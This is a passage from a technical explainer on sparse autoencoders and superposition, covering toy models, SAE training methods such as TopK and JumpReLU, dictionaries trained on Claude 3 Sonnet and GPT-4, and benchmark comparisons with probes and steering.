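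Five latents can separate the features as long as few are active together. Let latent *k* be ReLU(*wₖ* · *h* − 0.309), and let the decoder multiply it by 1.447*wₖ*. When only feature 1 is active at full strength, its latent is 0.691, the others are zero, and the decoder returns *w*₁ exactly. This is an SAE with an expansion factor of 2.5, and its encoder is the toy network's output layer. The network under study has already compressed five numbers into two. The SAE expands those two back into five, whereas a second bottleneck in the autoencoder would keep the features mixed.

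The additional latents do not add information, so the SAE can recover the five features only because they are sparse. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the SAE activates the latent for feature 2 instead. An exhaustive search for the sparsest code makes the same error, because one active latent is sparser than two. As in the earlier two-dimensional dictionary, only codes with a single active latent are recovered reliably.

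The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that a layer can both represent and give linear access to exponentially many features if only a few are active at once. The main constraint is *k*, the number of features active at the same time. According to Shi and colleagues, recovering every combination with a single linear map requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as *k*². Methods that search for a sparse code need a number roughly proportional to *k*, if the directions are suitable.

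The exponential figure assumes that *k* stays small as features are added. If each feature instead has a fixed probability *p* of being active, adding features also increases the average number active at once. For this case, Elhage and colleagues derive a limit on the number of features per dimension that is proportional to 1/(*p* ln(1/*p*)). The limit is almost seven times as high for features active in 0.1% of inputs as for features active in 1%.

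Elhage and colleagues considered three approaches to superposition. The first is to find an overcomplete set of directions, or dictionary, after training. The second is to train networks without superposition. In the toy networks, a penalty on the absolute values of *h* was enough to do this, but it increased the loss. They expected this approach to harm the performance of language models substantially, because these models store information about people whose names occur in fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Dedicating a neuron to every such person would require a far bigger network. The third approach combines the other two, using training to reduce superposition and a dictionary to handle what remains.

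In a comment published with the paper, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge describe an early test of the dictionary approach. They generated activations as sparse combinations of known directions and trained a one-layer SAE with an absolute-value penalty, which recovered those directions almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the SAEs were too small or undertrained.

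The toy model also suggests why VAEs have trouble disentangling data with many factors. Elhage and colleagues point out that research on disentanglement usually assumes a few important factors, such as an object's orientation, whereas the data may also contain many rare factors that matter only collectively. Each rare factor has a distribution far from Gaussian, but the sum of many is roughly Gaussian. A Gaussian prior could therefore push a VAE to mix rare factors in its latents, though Elhage and colleagues did not test this.

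### Evidence from language models

The toy networks prove that training can produce superposition, but *Toy Models of Superposition* cautions that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks." Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of readable and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but they were much less sure that the geometry would. *Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes only that superposition occurs in at least some situations, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls it a hypothesis for large language models.

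*Representational Capacity* (2026) makes a stronger claim, treating SAE studies as direct evidence of superposition. It argues that SAEs find more interpretable directions than an activation has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. The geometry is correct, but the person who trains an SAE chooses how many directions it has. An SAE with 131,072 latents and 512 inputs would return an overcomplete dictionary even if the network represented only 300 features. It would support superposition only if more than 512 of its latents matched distinct features that the network represents, and readable labels don't establish that.

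Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give another reason not to infer too much from the shape of a dictionary. If there are more directions than dimensions, and a linear readout returns each feature at its correct strength, the average squared interference is at least the square of the lower limit on coherence in the previous section. For five directions in two dimensions this is 0.375, which the regular pentagon attains. Closeness to this limit doesn't show that training has arranged the directions efficiently, because random directions came within 0.05% of it. All 40 published matrices tested, 24 of them SAE decoders, were further away, at 0.55% to 20% above the limit. SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy of a model were within 0.65% of the limit in all ten layers compared. What a model has learned therefore affects the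 dictionary by increasing the interference.

The weights between features provide more specific evidence. When features overlap, so do their connections, and some of the resulting weights are only noise. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random seeds. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the noise weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the weights that connect SAE latents to output tokens in real one-layer language models. The resemblance is suggestive, but the toy networks matched the real ones best when their training stopped early, and Olah, Turner and Conerly advise low confidence in all the note's claims.

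Shi and colleagues also review an argument by Liu and colleagues that loss caused by interference should fall as 1/*d*, where *d* is the model's width. The argument rests on the fact that when many directions are spread evenly over *d* dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/*d*. For openly available language models, Liu and colleagues found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Their analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the output layer, which has more directions than dimensions because a model's vocabulary is normally much larger than its width. The fit is therefore weak evidence about the intermediate layers, which SAEs are mostly used to study.

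Real networks must compute with their features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse, the network handled more of them than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to represent one feature each, while other neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to several others, a pattern researchers had also observed in language models.

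Later experiments show that such a result can easily mislead. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a rectifier separately to each of 100 features, and the network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task had unintentionally included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without it. On a corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the others, like the baseline. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on the loss as well as on how rare the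 features are.

### Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons prompted the superposition hypothesis, but they are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are perpendicular but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons. If the directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both neurons respond to both features. Two latents along these directions would still separate the features perfectly, so a wide code would be unnecessary.

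Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random starting weights sometimes tied several features to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity then kept them there. Another possible cause is that sharing a neuron can lower the loss, as it does in the next-word calculation by Bricken and colleagues. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model.

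Part of the apparent structure may come from how people examine neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the texts that most strongly activated a neuron and compared them with the texts furthest along a random direction. Shi and colleagues report that Bolukbasi's team found coherent patterns about equally often in both. We therefore cannot determine how many features the network has by listing the patterns for each neuron.

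### Features that occur together

The basic toy model assumes that features are independent, but a language model's features are not. When two features in the pentagon are active together, the network reads them correctly if they are neighbours and confuses them if they are not, so placing features that often occur together side by side should reduce errors. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this. Their networks tended to give correlated features perpendicular directions, and placed them close together when there was no room. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that interference between correlated features can be useful, because each active feature helps to reconstruct the others. Their networks formed clusters of related features and circular arrangements. Researchers have seen both in language models, and the standard account of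 superposition did not explain them.

Correlation between features also limits what any dictionary can recover. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of features. The two features in each pair were always active together, but their strengths were unrelated. When the pairs were very rarely active, the network stored all six features in a hexagon, with partners next to each other. When the pairs were active more often, the network stored each one as a single direction that recorded only the sum of the two strengths. The activation then doesn't contain the difference between the strengths, so a dictionary can't recover it with any number of latents.

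Features are even harder to count if some of them are not single directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) questions that assumption more generally, and *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a simple example in which a network represents rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails in three dimensions. The three hand shapes lie in a plane, and the two sides of the coin lie on a line perpendicular to it. Current methods would return five separate directions and lose the fact that the hand shapes belong together. The hand shapes are in superposition if they are three features, because they share two dimensions, but not if they are three values of one two-dimensional feature. Even then, a reader may want a latent for each.

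## Sparse autoencoders on language models, from 4,096 latents to millions

Bricken and colleagues applied the same approach to a language model, where they couldn't check what a wide code recovered against known features, as researchers could with the toy networks. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. The transformer had one layer, with 512 neurons in its MLP block. Their main SAE had 4,096 latents, an expansion factor of 8. In such a small model, each latent affects the predictions almost linearly, so they could estimate its effect directly from the weights.

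### Encoder, decoder and loss

The SAE computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*r* = *b* + *Vz*

The encoder first subtracts the offset *b* from the activation *x*. For each latent, it takes the dot product of the result with one row of *W*, adds a bias from *c*, and replaces a negative total with zero. The bias determines how closely an input must match before the latent becomes active. The decoder multiplies each latent by its direction, a column of *V*, and adds the results to *b*. Training minimises

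‖*x* − *r*‖² + *λ* Σ *zᵢ*

No latent is negative, so the sum is also the sum of absolute values, or L1 norm, which gives the L1 penalty its name.

As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, training could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder's directions by the same factor. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that this would leave the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged.

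Bricken and colleagues therefore keep every decoder direction at length 1. A later alternative, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses, is a penalty that multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction. Shrinking the activation and lengthening the direction in proportion then leaves the penalty unchanged.

The encoder and decoder have separate weights, which helps to distinguish similar features. Suppose two decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If the encoder used the same directions, the input (1, 0) would give dot products of 1 and 0.8, and both latents would respond. With the encoder directions (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), each latent responds only to its own feature. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions in their trained SAEs had encoder directions that pointed further apart. Neel Nanda, who replicated the main results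 on another one-layer model, measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, compared with 0.6 in the example above.

### The reasons for an overcomplete dictionary

Bricken and colleagues chose more latents than neurons because they expected superposition, and relied on sparsity to separate the features. They contrasted this with disentanglement research, including work on VAEs, which usually looks for as many factors as the code has dimensions. Under superposition, a code of that size would have to discard many features to give each remaining one its own latent.

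They also tried several classical dictionary learning methods, but preferred the SAE because it can train on billions of activations and because they worried that an iterative search might be "too strong" and find features that the model itself cannot use. An SAE encoder resembles an MLP layer, so its ability to separate features should be similar to the model's own.

By this reasoning, the weakness of a one-pass encoder is an advantage only if the encoder's mistakes resemble the model's. Bricken and colleagues did not test that directly. They found that wider dictionaries kept revealing more and rarer features, which suggests that even this small model had features they had not yet found. This finding is weaker evidence for a particular number of features, since a wider dictionary can also divide a broad feature into narrower ones.

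### Latents for Arabic script and base64

One of the 4,096 latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its value is above 5. Across 40 million tokens, the latent's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic test for Arabic script. It misses some cases, such as the prefix "al-", where another latent for Arabic script is active instead.

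No single neuron does this. The neuron that correlates best with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons. A researcher checking neurons one by one would almost certainly have missed it.

SAE training uses only the model's activations, so the model's later computation provides an independent check on the latents. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they held a latent at a high value while the model generated text, the text matched their interpretation of it. These interventions show that the model uses the direction, which readable examples alone could not show.

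Another latent responds to base64, a way of writing binary data with 64 ordinary characters. Its correlation with an automatic test is only 0.38, mainly because the test also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which the SAE has a separate latent. Two more latents cover parts of base64 text. One responds mostly to single digits, and the other to strings that contain readable text when decoded, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

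Bricken and colleagues say they selected these examples because they were easy to analyse. To check whether the latents depended on one model, they trained a second transformer from a different random seed and trained an SAE on it. The closest matches to the Arabic and base64 latents had correlations of 0.91 and 0.85. Over all latents, the median correlation with the best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Similar features therefore tend to recur, although many matches are imperfect.

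### How readable and complete the dictionary is

To evaluate more typical latents, one of the researchers rated 412 ranges of activity from 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The scale went up to 14 points and covered confidence in the interpretation, how well it fitted the examples and the effects on output tokens, and how specific it was. The examples came from the whole range of activity, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning if the rater sees only its strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median range for latents scored 12.

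This is a large difference, but it comes from one rater who helped write the paper. The difference was smaller in an automated test. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron, then used the explanation to predict which output tokens that latent or neuron made more likely. Its average accuracy was 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Both methods measured how readable the latents are rather than how much of the model they cover.

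To test coverage, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss in predicting text rose. It rose 21% as much as it did when they removed the MLP's contribution altogether, so they describe 79% of the loss as recovered. An SAE with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Removing the whole MLP is a very weak baseline, though. They report that in informal experiments, a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages.

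### Shrinkage and its remedies

The L1 penalty reduces the values of latents that should be active. For a latent whose direction has length 1 and does not overlap with any other active direction, training minimises (*a* − *z*)² + *λz*, where *a* is the feature's strength in the input and *z* is the latent's value. The best value is *z* = *a* − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 1, a feature of strength 4 gives a latent of 3.5, a feature of strength 1 gives 0.5, and a feature below 0.5 gives 0. A smaller *λ* would reduce this shrinkage but let more latents be active.

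Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They took trained SAEs, held the active latents for each input fixed, and searched for the latent values that best reconstructed it. For SAEs with an L1 penalty, the values went up on average, as the calculation predicts. TopK SAEs, their preferred alternative, showed no such bias.

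TopK keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone, and the designer sets L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable *λ*. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, TopK reconstructed activations better than an L1-trained SAE with the same L0, and its advantage grew with width. Correcting the L1-trained SAE's latent values closed only part of the gap, so its sets of active latents must also have been worse.

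TopK uses exactly *k* latents for every token, whether the text is simple or complicated, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents over a batch of tokens, so the number can differ between tokens. Gao and colleagues also found that SAEs trained with TopK adapt too closely to their value of *k*. Allowing slightly more active latents after training improved the reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. Training with two values of *k* at once solved this problem.

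JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate it with a latent whose value before activation is high when the feature is present, and low but not always negative when the feature is absent.

| Feature | Value before activation function | ReLU | ReLU with bias lowered by 1 | JumpReLU with threshold 2 |
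|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakly present | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Strongly present | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

With an ordinary ReLU, a latent can be active even when its feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias can prevent this, but it also reduces the latent's value when the feature is present. For example, lowering the bias by 1 reduces a strong activation from 5 to 4 and a weak one from 3 to 2. Multiplying the encoder's weights and bias by 1.25 would then restore the strong activation to 5 but raise the weak one only to 2.5. JumpReLU avoids this problem by setting values below a threshold to zero and leaving values above it unchanged.

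The loss for a JumpReLU SAE is ‖*x* − *r*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀, which penalises the number of active latents rather than their size. If a latent does not overlap with the others, activating it reduces the squared error by *z*² and adds *λ* to the penalty, so the best threshold is √*λ*. With *λ* = 4, this gives the threshold of 2 in the table.

Gradient descent cannot learn the thresholds directly. For a particular input, a tiny change in a threshold almost never changes which latents are active, so the gradient of L0 is zero. But L0 averaged over many inputs does change smoothly, because a few inputs always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how this average changes from the inputs within a narrow window around the threshold.

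"Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders" compares the methods on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with 131,072 latents. At the same average number of active latents per token (L0), JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. Human raters and automated tests found randomly chosen latents about equally interpretable across methods, so the new activation functions improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy without making individual latents clearer. JumpReLU and TopK also produced more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the JumpReLU dictionary.

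### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on models that people used. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an expansion factor of 100 for an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons would require about 20 billion weights, and that training the SAE could take more compute than training the language model itself. In 2024, two groups built much larger SAEs than before. Both decomposed the residual stream, which is the vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, and is smaller than the MLP layer.

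For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network.

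Many latents in these large dictionaries are dead, meaning they never activate in a large sample of text. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Language model | Latents | Dead | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |
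| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

The sample was 100 million tokens for the one-layer transformer and 10 million for the others, so the first percentage is not strictly comparable with the rest. The widest SAE for Claude had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many were ever active. The SAE for GPT-4 had more usable latents than the widest one for Claude, although it had half as many in total.

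A dead latent stays dead because the rectifier passes back no gradient while its output is zero. Bricken and colleagues restarted dead latents at four points during training. They sampled activations that the SAE reconstructed poorly and set each dead latent's direction to one of them. They gave each restarted latent small encoder weights so that it responded weakly at first and did not disturb the rest of the network.

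Gao and colleagues used two other methods. They started training with each latent's encoder and decoder directions parallel, and added a second loss that trains the dead latents closest to activating to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. The second loss gives dead latents a gradient again and adds about 10% more computation. In a test on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, up to 90% of latents died without these measures.

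Templeton and colleagues found that latents in Claude could represent abstract concepts. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Another responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Many respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Changing a latent's value could alter the model's output in a way that matched the latent's interpretation. The group also found latents for deception and bias, but cautioned that a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

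An SAE can have a high reconstruction score even if its reconstructions make the model perform much worse. When Gao and colleagues inserted their reconstructions into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% when the baseline was removing the activation completely, as in the test with the one-layer transformer. Removal is an even weaker baseline for the residual stream, because it destroys nearly everything the model has computed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes its dictionaries as incomplete. Gao and colleagues report that many randomly sampled activations of their GPT-4 latents still did not fit a single meaning.

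Labels can also make latents seem better explained than they are. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" covers these cases and scores well on a common automated test, but it also predicts activity in many places where the latent is inactive. This error becomes more serious in wide dictionaries, whose latents are often more specific.

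### Widths and uses in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work uses SAEs that other researchers trained. Gemma Scope, a public collection from 2024, includes SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with between 16,384 and about a million latents. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the expansion factors range from about 7 to 455. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the collection's standard versions, which have an average L0 close to 100.

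Google followed Gemma Scope with Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a study of how stable the sets of active latents are, uses Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. These SAEs combine JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, which also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input alone. The study also includes SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

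These dictionaries are much narrower than the largest ones from 2024, and researchers use them for a wider range of questions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study how additional training changes a model internally. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether automatically written labels still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. Its main SAEs for Gemma 3 27B have 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 are active on average.

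*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looks for planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models using transcoders with 163,840 latents. Transcoders resemble SAEs, but they predict an MLP block's output from its input, which lets researchers trace how one set of readable latents leads to another. The paper attributes the reduction in polysemanticity to making the sparse code much larger than the input.

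New SAE designs are not always trained on as much data as established ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trains BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on about 50 million tokens, while the Gemma Scope SAEs it evaluates were trained on 4 to 16 billion. A difference in quality between the two groups could therefore come from training length as well as design.

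### Is a wide sparse code still compression?

An SAE code has more entries than its input, but it can take far fewer bits to store. Suppose 20 of 4,096 latents are active. The others are all zero, so we only need to record which latents are active and their values. Identifying one latent takes 12 bits, because 2¹² is 4,096, so listing 20 in order takes 240 bits. The order doesn't matter, which saves log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits, and leaves about 179. Storing each value with 8 bits adds 160, for a total of about 339 bits. The original activation has 512 numbers, which take 4,096 bits at the same precision.

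Doubling the width adds only one bit for each active latent.

| Latents | Bits to name 20 of them | Total with 8-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 179 | 339 |
| 8,192 | 199 | 359 |
| 131,072 | 279 | 439 |
| 16,777,216 | 419 | 579 |

The number of active latents has a much larger effect on the code's length. At a width of 4,096, the code takes more bits than the original activation once about 310 latents are active. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and 100 of them active, the same calculation gives about 1,675 bits, compared with 18,432 bits for the 2,304 numbers in the original activation.

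These comparisons are only illustrative because the reconstruction errors differ. An 8-bit copy of the activation is almost exact, while an SAE loses part of it. A proper comparison would measure how many bits each method needs for the same error. The raw figure of 4,096 bits is also higher than necessary. In one sample from Bricken and colleagues, neurons were at zero 54% of the time, so recording which neurons are active and storing only their values would reduce the total to roughly 2,400 bits. As with Hinton and Salakhutdinov's digits, the receiver also needs the decoder, which here has about 2.1 million weights.

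Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 SAEs that predicts the squared error, relative to always predicting the average activation, from the number of latents and *k*. With 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, the error is about 0.42. Making the dictionary eight times as wide reduces it to 0.36 and adds 96 bits to the code. Keeping the original width and raising *k* to 128 reduces it to 0.34, but adds about 1,800 bits if values again take 8 bits each. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces error with few added bits, but it takes much more computation. The number of training tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grew roughly as the 0.65th power of the width, so doubling the width about triples the total computation. Even with unlimited width, the formula predicts an error of 0.20 for *k* = 32.

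Gao and colleagues describe a wider dictionary as "a looser information bottleneck" and therefore consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors between SAEs of different widths. A wider SAE may have a lower error simply because each active latent is chosen from a larger set, which lets the code carry more information.

The shortest code is also not necessarily the most readable. Bricken and colleagues tried comparing SAEs by the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but the results did not generally match their judgement of which latents were interpretable. SAEs with hundreds of active latents and low error could have a lower total than sparser ones with higher error. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent. If each of the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used in training had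 its own latent, about 33 bits would identify the active one. This would compress the activations far more than a real SAE does, but like the serial-number autoencoder, it would reveal nothing about what they have in common.

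## Wide dictionaries tested against simpler methods

Low reconstruction error alone doesn't justify using a wide SAE. It is more informative to apply several methods to the same activations and compare how readable or useful the results are. Simpler methods have outperformed SAEs in many of these comparisons, though usually for reasons that have little to do with width.

### Automated interpretability scores

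A dictionary with thousands of latents is too large to rate by hand, so researchers use language models to explain latents and check the explanations. Huben and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had introduced for neurons. They recorded a latent's value on every token of 50,000 text fragments and rescaled the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 read five fragments on which the latent was very active and wrote an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's value on each token of ten other fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

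Even readable latents often score well below 1. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, one for the number 5 (and, more weakly, personal names) scored 0.57, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. A latent that GPT-4 explained as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so the explanation was useless for prediction.

Huben and colleagues compared SAE latents with principal components, independent components, random directions and the individual coordinates of the activation. They scored 150 directions from each method for interpretability, using an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. The SAE latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in the last layer. In the MLP layers, where the coordinates are neurons,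 many latents were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others were dead.

The comparison might favour SAEs because a latent is active only above a threshold, while a principal component is positive for a large share of inputs. To check this, Huben and colleagues kept only the largest few components for each activation, matching the number of active latents in an SAE. The difference in sparsity explained only a small part of the gap in scores. Every method scored lower when the explanations were scored on random fragments alone, but the SAE latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers.

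Latents in dictionaries with fewer entries than the activation has dimensions were about as interpretable as those in overcomplete ones, so width did not cause the high scores. Wider dictionaries did provide a larger number of interpretable latents and reconstruct the activations more accurately. A test of the latents' effects on the model also suggests that the benefit comes from sparsity. Huben and colleagues changed a name in a sentence, then copied latent values from the altered sentence into the original until the model's output matched its output for the altered sentence. This took fewer changes with sparse latents than with principal components, but an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage.

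*Sparse Transformer* (2026) separates the effects of width and sparsity more cleanly, although it makes a language model's own neurons sparse instead of training an SAE. It measures how accurately GPT-4o-mini, given an explanation of a neuron, can tell whether that neuron is active in a piece of text, so guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model scored 0.565. Raising only the width setting, from 1 to 32, increased this to 0.667. Enforcing sparsity at the larger width increased it further to 0.866, about twice the gain from width.

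### Detecting known concepts

If SAE latents correspond to concepts, they should make those concepts easier to detect. Researchers usually detect a concept with a linear probe, a classifier they train on activations with labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes on SAE latents in 113 tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and happy tweets.

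The classifier for each task was a logistic regression trained on the latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, usually 16 or 128 of them. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and only then uses the test data. This avoids comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline, which would be unfair because one of the probes might do well on the test data by luck. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. When SAE probes were added, the practitioner chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average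 performance fell slightly.

SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, or randomly flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes might have helped with such poor data because a few readable latents would be harder to overfit than a full activation. They also tended to do worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

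Part of the problem was that some selected latents were irrelevant to the task. A probe for the phrase "living room" used a latent for mentions of living rooms and another for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent with the most relevant description raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 in this task, and by 0.052 in a task about whether a text answers a question.

These results are only weak evidence against wide dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered, while SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes. Extreme sparsity therefore seems to reduce accuracy, probably because the code omits more of the activation. Peng and colleagues point out a more basic disadvantage, which is that an SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information about a concept that the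 activation lacks. SAE probes can therefore outperform probes trained on the activation only if the code makes the information easier to use.

### AxBench and the role of labels

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. They steered a model by adding a direction to its activations while it wrote an answer, aiming to introduce a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They sampled 500 concepts per layer from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, using two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The supervised methods received 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept. The detection tests included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

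A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score was their harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 gave 1.2. A 0 on any rating made the overall score 0, even if the answer mentioned the concept fluently but ignored the instruction.

| Method | Labelled examples used | Detection (AUC) | Steering |
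|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two average activations | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for detection and steering | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
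| First principal component of positive examples | Positive only | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Using labelled examples instead of published descriptions to choose a latent raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary stayed the same, so most of the difference in detection came from the choice of latent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor result was partly due to the descriptions, which were often shallow and focused on individual tokens. But 0.917 is not impressive, because a classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, reached 0.914. A language model wrote the examples with instructions to include the concept, and its choice of words made many of them easy to recognise.

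Better detection did not improve steering. The latent chosen with examples steered slightly worse than the one chosen by description, and linear probes, which were excellent detectors, steered worse than both. A direction can reliably indicate a concept without affecting the model's output much. SAEs slightly outperformed PCA on both tests, even though PCA had examples of the concept.

*AxBench* mainly shows the disadvantage of learning a dictionary without supervision. An SAE must already have a suitable latent for a concept before anyone names it, and someone must then find that latent. A method with labelled examples only has to learn one direction. A narrow VAE or a bottleneck autoencoder would have the same disadvantage as the SAE, so the test is no reason to prefer a narrow code. Feature hedging, one of several other proposed causes of poor SAE performance, occurs in dictionaries that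 are too narrow.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues underestimated SAEs. When they selected and labelled latents with supervision, the SAEs came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. They also found evidence that very sparse codes may not be necessary for steering. However, their method needs labelled data, so it loses SAEs' advantage of finding concepts without labels.

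### Random networks

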